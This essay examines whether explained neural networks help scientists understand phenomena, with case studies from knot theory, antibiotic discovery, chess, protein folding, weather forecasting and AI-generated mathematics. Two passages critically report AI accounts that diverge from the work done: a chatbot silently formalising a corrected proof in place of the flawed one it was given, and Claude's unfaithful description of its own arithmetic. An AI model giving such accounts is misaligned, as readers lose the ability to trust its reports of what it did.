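Let f be the phenomenon, h the model and g the explanation of the model. Reliability is how well the outputs of h match those of f, and faithfulness is how well g matches h. A scientist who wants to know how the phenomenon works also needs to know how similar h and f are in the way they get from input to output, and neither reliability nor faithfulness measures this.

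A staircase lamp is a simple example. It has a switch at each end of the stairs and lights up when exactly one of them is up. Two wires inside the wall connect the switches. One carries the current when only the lower switch is up, and the other when only the upper switch is up. Let a and b be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. Two models predict the lamp perfectly:

two-route model: a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

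difference model: (a − b)²

Both models give 1 if exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise. The two-route model has a term for each wire. The other model squares the difference between the two switch values, which nothing in the wiring does. Shapley values are the same for both models because they depend only on the outputs. A faithful account of each calculation would show that the models differ, but not which of them resembles the wiring.

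Someone with only the two-route model might correctly conclude that there are two routes in the wall, while someone with only the difference model might wrongly conclude that a device in the wall compares the switches. Their evidence is equally good, since each has a perfect model and a faithful explanation of it. Oh and Jin therefore say that the first person is right by luck and doesn't *know* how the lamp works.

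Real networks also reach the same answers in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks trained on modular addition can switch abruptly between the clock and pizza algorithms when researchers vary the network's width or the strength of one of its components. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that networks often use several mechanisms where they could reuse one, so good performance does not guarantee a sensible internal structure.

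A model may have more than one faithful explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that several algorithms could pass the usual tests for matching its internal workings.

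### Whether interventions close the gap

An electrician could settle the question about the lamp by cutting a wire. The lamp would then light up in only one of the two cases. Deleting the matching term from the two-route model gives the same result, while the difference model has no such term to delete. Oh and Jin accept that such interventions can settle questions about structure, but insist that the knowledge behind them comes from outside the model and its explanation.

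Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that show which side of the body is which. Swapping markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps were right that the networks relied on the markers. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps did not distinguish markers from signs of disease. To do that, the researchers had to know what radiologists look for and where the images came from.

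A shortcut that holds everywhere would be harder to find. Suppose that patients with a disease always lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy people. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease would then give the same answers on every image anyone could collect, so more data of the same kind couldn't distinguish them. An image of a patient with the disease lying as a healthy person does would show which was which, but researchers would have to arrange such a case, for example by editing an image or finding a ward where everyone lies in the same position.

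Oh and Jin are right that somebody has to supply this knowledge, but researchers can learn a lot with only a little of it. To choose the right ward, they only need to know how its staff take X-rays, not what the disease looks like in a lung.

A theorem from decision theory also suggests that Oh and Jin's idea of reliability is too narrow. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any system that keeps making nearly optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Others can recover this causal model from the system's decisions. A model of the lamp that predicted the result of cutting either wire, as well as of flipping either switch, would have to represent both routes in some form. Oh and Jin's perfect models match the world for every input, but they may wrongly predict the effects of interventions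 on the parts between input and output. A model that also predicted those effects correctly would match much of what Oh and Jin mean by structure, which includes what would happen if things were different.

The theorem doesn't apply to most scientific uses of networks, because researchers usually train and test the networks on records of what happened, not on a wide range of interventions. Researchers would also need some idea of which parts to change to choose the right interventions.

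Another way to bring in knowledge is to allow only models that fit a known causal structure. Oh and Jin reply that scientists then get back the structure they assumed, and that the network can still carry out each step differently from the real process. For example, a medical network that must detect a disease before it can give a diagnosis can't use the patient's position in place of the disease, but the way it detects the disease need not resemble any process in the body.

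How much this matters depends on the level of detail a scientist asks about. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm when described more abstractly. Each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the correct answer is the number that all the sets share. A network and the phenomenon it models can likewise work the same way at this more abstract level while differing in low-level detail, so such a difference doesn't by itself make an explanation wrong. Schelling's coins don't decide to move as people do, but that doesn't matter to someone asking whether mild preferences are enough to segregate a city.

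### What "providing understanding" could mean

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what a network is supposed to provide. Beisbart denies that a scientist can usually explain an event just by running a network that predicts it. Sullivan doesn't claim otherwise; she says that Deep Patient can't yet explain why a particular patient fell ill. Both agree that networks can suggest hypotheses. Oh and Jin add that even a hypothesis needs some support from outside the model before it deserves to be taken seriously, because useful features and accidents of the training data look the same in a faithful explanation of the model.

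They still disagree about whether a network can be part of an explanation once scientists have good evidence for the link between the network and the phenomenon. Sullivan thinks it can, just as Schelling's model explains segregation where people have the preferences it assumes. But people can state Schelling's rule and reason with it. If dermatologists found a new visual sign of melanoma with a network's help and confirmed it, they could describe the sign in a textbook and would no longer need the network for the explanation.

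The harder case is a pattern that scientists have confirmed in trials but no one can state because it involves too many features. Scientists could still use the network to answer what-if questions about the disease correctly. Beisbart says any understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together, and that this isn't the human understanding he was asking about. Crook and Kästner think scientific understanding always draws on many sources spread across a field, which makes reliance on a computer seem less unusual. But they also adopt a version of de Regt's test, which requires a person to see roughly what will happen without calculating it exactly. A doctor who had to run the network for every question would fail this test, even if all the answers were correct.

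## What explained models have given to science so far

In the best-known scientific success of an explanation method, the people involved no longer needed the network once they had finished.

### Three numbers that describe a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots are the same if someone can bend one into the other without cutting it. Invariants are quantities that bending can't change. Some, such as volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Another, the signature σ, is a whole number that comes from algebra. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of Oxford suspected the two kinds were connected but didn't know how.

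They worked with Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, who described the project in *Nature* in 2021. The team trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants, and it was right for 78% of knots it hadn't seen, far better than guessing. They then averaged the size of the gradient for each input over many knots, and three inputs stood out. A second network given only those three did nearly as well, which confirmed that they contained most of the useful information.

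All three describe a thin tube around the knot. If someone cuts the tube's surface open and flattens it, the result is a parallelogram, with one side λ running along the knot and the other side μ running around it. Mathematicians can write λ as a real number and μ as a complex one, which has a real and an imaginary part, so the shape takes three numbers. The team combined them into a new quantity,

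slope = Re(λ/μ),

where Re means the real part, and found that the slope was usually close to 2σ. Their first conjecture was that the gap between the two is never larger than a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant. Several large collections of knots supported this, but it was false, and the mathematicians themselves constructed the counterexamples. They then brought in another invariant that had ranked fairly high in the attributions, the injectivity radius inj, and proved that

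|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

for some constant c. The injectivity radius is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops, and the theorem then allows a large gap. In later work they found which loops are responsible, namely short ones that link the knot an odd number of times.

The mathematicians produced a proof that anyone with the training can follow, so this is the kind of case Duede had in mind. But the attribution only shortened a list, and specialists still had to recognise that λ and μ belong together, see that the first conjecture might fail, and find the proof. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a review that deep learning had played a small role and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. He may be right, since older methods are good at finding relations this close to a straight line.

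### From a molecule to a class of molecules

Chemists have to test a compound to know whether it kills bacteria. In a *Nature* paper of December 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds on human cells and on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin and blood infections. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to predict the effects of 12,076,365 other compounds.

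The explanation method took a molecule with a high predicted score and removed atoms and bonds from its edges to find a small connected piece that still scored high by itself, which Wong and colleagues called a rationale. Compounds that share a rationale form a candidate class, so a chemist can look for a family of related drugs, not just one promising molecule.

The researchers obtained and tested 283 compounds, and the active ones were concentrated in the classes identified from the rationales. One class worked against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many common antibiotics. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, it cut the number of bacteria about tenfold. This is promising, but most compounds that work in mice never become medicines.

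The rationale showed which part of the molecule the network responded to, but not how that part kills bacteria. To learn that, the researchers had to run laboratory experiments, which suggested that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane that the cell uses for energy.

The researchers did not need an explanation to find an antibiotic. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues, in the same laboratory at MIT, had used a network without one to find halicin, which also worked in mice and seems to attack bacteria in a similar way. The explanation gave chemists a class of compounds to vary and a way to discard candidates whose rationale merely repeats the core of a known antibiotic.

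### Four grandmasters and a machine's ideas

Knot theorists and chemists already had names for the features that the networks picked out. In a paper posted in 2023 and later published in *PNAS*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people ideas that have no name. They took these ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself, without data from human games.

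When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores the line of play it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers recorded the network's activations along both and looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for each pair, where z⁺ comes from a preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. Among the directions that fit, they chose one that used few units. This resembles the concept vectors of Kim and colleagues, except that nobody supplies examples of a concept chosen in advance.

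Most such directions are useless to a chess player, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a direction only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero got better at choosing the right moves after training on positions that illustrated it. They also required the direction to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, to exclude ideas that players already have.

Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each attempted only about a dozen puzzles per round, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more puzzle solved. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or only that the right answers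 in this experiment tended to be strange-looking moves.

If they did learn the concepts, they gained one of the abilities on Hills's list, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, though they may not be able to state the reason. That would probably be enough for a chess coach, but a scientist usually wants to publish the idea, which requires someone to put it into words.

### Protein structures without the folding

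AlphaFold 2, the most celebrated scientific network, involved no explanation method. It uses a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the shape the protein folds into. Its public database covers more than 200 million proteins (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*), and two of AlphaFold's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But people gave AlphaFold its problem, its data and its measure of success, and King points out that such a predictor need not form any explanatory hypotheses. He contrasts these systems with Adam, a robot that he and his colleagues built in the 2000s. Adam used logic to state competing hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, and ran the experiments.

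AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape but doesn't describe how the chain reaches it. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, quote the structural biologists Anastassis Perrakis and Titia Sixma, who give haemoglobin as an example. AlphaFold correctly predicts the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature that chain would never have this shape alone or without haem, the iron-containing molecule it carries. A program that worked out the shape from the forces between atoms should need the haem. Jeffrey Skolnick and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold succeeds anyway because the library of known structures already includes nearly every basic shape that a compact section of protein can take.

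AlphaFold has helped biologists understand a good deal, although the question of how proteins fold is about as open as it was before. If they know a protein's shape, which AlphaFold predicts, they can often explain why a drug fits it or why a mutation disables it. They use AlphaFold roughly as they use a microscope, as a source of facts for explaining something else.

Predicted structures can also mislead people who read them as explanations. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together, and the picture seems to show why the molecule binds. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues tested this by using a computer to replace the amino acids that hold the molecule in place, either with ones that can't hold it or with bulky ones that fill the space. The programs often put the molecule in the same place anyway, sometimes overlapping with the protein's atoms.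 They had apparently learned where such molecules usually go. A chemist who took the picture as evidence that a certain contact causes the binding might spend months strengthening that contact, even though it had no influence on the prediction.

A similar problem turned up in cell biology that year. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared several large networks that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers switch genes on or off. For pairs of genes, they also tested a deliberately simple model that adds up the changes from each gene alone. None of the networks predicted more accurately than this model. Some had trained on data from millions of cells, and developers had hoped they would learn how genes regulate one another.

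Laboratory experiments do sometimes support a proposed mechanism. Also in 2025, a team led by Stokes, now at McMaster University, reported on enterololin, a compound that attacks certain gut bacteria. The team used a program that predicts how molecules dock with proteins to identify a possible target. This was a set of proteins that helps move lipoproteins (proteins with fats attached) to the bacterium's outer membrane. The team then grew resistant bacteria and found mutations in the genes for those proteins. Laboratories seldom publish failed predictions of this kind, so it is hard to say how often they are wrong.

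### Weather forecasts from past weather

Learned models have improved weather forecasting, as AlphaFold improved the prediction of protein structures. GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather data. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on 90% of the 1,380 measures they compared. The European forecasting centre has run its own learned model alongside the physics-based one since February 2025.

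Meteorologists can use AI weather models for experiments, though they did not learn new laws of the atmosphere from them. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added an artificial source of heat over the tropics to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, and found that it produced much the same pattern of winds and waves as theory predicts. Such tests give some reason to think that the model has done more than memorize past weather maps. They also depend on theory, because without it nobody could have judged whether the response was right.

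The models are less dependable outside the range of their training data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained a learned weather model after removing all the strongest tropical cyclones from its data. It then failed to forecast storms of the highest category and predicted weaker ones instead. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, so it had applied some of what it learned from storms in other oceans.

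Climate scientists have met the same limit. Buijsman and Durán describe a network trained to replace the computationally intensive part of a climate model that simulates clouds. It failed when the sea surface was more than four degrees warmer than in its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes this failure to the network not representing convection, the rising of warm air. This matters less to weather forecasters, who can check a forecast the next day, than to people who want to know about the climate in 2100.

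### Theorems without readers

In the knot project, people wrote the proof using a hint from a network. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, in which an unreleased model had also produced the proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and a typical result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

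Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with such code at the time of release. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reported that about 42% of the main results had it. If the Lean statement matches what the mathematicians mean and the code passes the check, the theorem is true, even if no human has read the proof.

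One of the claims concerns multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method needs about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n tables. Mathematicians have long looked for the smallest exponent ω such that roughly n^ω steps are enough, and the record stood at about 2.37. The new manuscript claims that ω is at most 2.25. For tables with a thousand rows, that would mean about 5.6 million steps instead of a billion, before counting constant factors, which may be enormous. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 families, lists this result as formalised in Lean and notes that the proof shows a fast method must exist without giving one. Human mathematicians also prove things this way, but Xie found "existence instead of construction" to be a recurring pattern in the collection.

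### A certificate for a different proof

A Lean check establishes the theorem, and readers naturally assume that it also vouches for the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it need not. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which can't be right, because at x = 0 that gives −1 and p(0) is 1. They asked for the argument in Lean. The chatbot found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the true statement. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

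Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had published the solution with Lean code in September. At one step, the written proof states a bound that uses four more derivatives of a function than the result has. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five more and reaches its bound through a different sum. Elsewhere, the code proves a different inequality by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports Hansen's opinion that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

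The written paper is then much like Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. The result is reliable, but the account people read may not describe what makes it reliable. This problem is easier to fix in mathematics because readers can check the written proof, which may be correct even if it differs from the certified one.

### How mathematicians have received the manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the proofs without Lean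 code, Infobae reports. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Opinions of the mathematics vary widely. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a human author of the claimed advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would get "an instant Fields Medal". Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

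After the Navier–Stokes announcement but before the October release, 28 Fields Medal winners raised the objection that bears most on understanding. They warned in an open letter that AI companies that test their models on open problems may close off lines of research without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter by early October. Mathematicians often value an unsolved problem for what they invent while trying to solve it, and a bare answer removes the incentive to try. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete? (2026)* adds that mathematicians now have to check the proofs and find the ideas in them, which they didn't ask to do.

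They have started on that work. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes seminars on individual results, expositions by human authors and attempts to generalise. It also suggests why many still feel that something is missing: authors come to understand a proof partly by writing it, and no person wrote these. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) calls the necessary work "proof digestion", in which a group studies a machine-made proof, establishes which of its ideas are new and which are already in the literature, and publishes a version that others can build on. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted took a similar view and called the release the start of a process, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

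AI proofs may take a long time to understand because they have an unusual structure. A mathematician who needs the same argument five times states it once as a lemma and cites it. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much of the shortening available from such reuse formal proofs achieve. The figure was 73% for mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean proofs, and 31% for AI proofs. Among proofs that call no automatic tools, it was 86% for human proofs and 55% for AI proofs. A good lemma often marks the idea that makes a proof work, so readers of AI proofs have fewer clues to the main ideas. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared human and AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and found that, judging by which earlier results they cited, proofs from different AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as closely as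 they resembled the human proofs.

People may be able to use part of a proof before anyone understands all of it. Xie reports taking a lemma from a manuscript about circuits with three layers of logic gates and using it to derive a lower bound on the size of circuits with any fixed number of layers, three or more. The proof of that bound is to appear in a separate paper, so other mathematicians have yet to examine it. Xie's survey also relied on AI to read the manuscripts, and Xie did not run any of the Lean code. Still, if people can use the manuscripts' ideas to prove things that the model didn't, that would show they understand at least those ideas.

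The *Hindustan Times* article on OpenAI's approach reports that the company announced three more results on 26 October, including a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that particle physicists rely on, exists in the strict sense that mathematicians require. OpenAI has withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do, so outsiders cannot check it or learn from it.

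*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) observes that trust in mathematics is moving from the referee to the Lean compiler. Both check for mistakes, but only the referee judges whether the paper is clear and interesting enough for others to read.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett had warned in *Nature* in March 2024 that AI could bring about a kind of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They described three illusions to which scientists who rely on AI may be prone:

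- **Explanatory depth.** Researchers think they understand a phenomenon better than they do because they have a tool that predicts it well.
- **Exploratory breadth.** They think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that the tool can test.
- **Objectivity.** They think the tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its makers.

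Messeri and Crockett fear that these illusions would reinforce one another as more scientists adopt the same tools. Research would narrow to the questions and methods that suit AI, and fewer people would be able to notice what it leaves out.

The warning drew on earlier research in psychology and the social sciences, and included no measurements of scientists using AI. Qianyue Hao and colleagues have since analysed 41.3 million papers for a study published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and got nearly five times as many citations, but papers that used AI covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower. This fits the worry about breadth, though the study didn't measure understanding, and it can't show that AI caused the narrowing, because scientists who adopt AI may already work in fields with plenty of data.

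Some philosophers and scientists think the danger isn't new. Jakob Ortmann argued in 2025 that scientists have always depended on instruments and colleagues whose work they can't fully check, and that depending on AI raises no new problem in principle. In a collection of short essays in *PNAS* the same year, Eric Schulz and colleagues compared working with a language model to working with a human collaborator, who also makes mistakes and whose work needs checking.

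Both replies are fair answers to the worry about dependence. A biologist who uses a predicted protein structure without understanding AlphaFold is no worse off than one who uses a microscope without understanding lenses. The replies are weaker against the worry about everyone using the same tool. Colleagues usually catch each other's mistakes because they have different training and methods, and they would catch fewer if they all consulted one model. In the knot project, every large collection of examples supported the first conjecture. Juhász and Lackenby's team was able to disprove it because its members knew another way to build knots.
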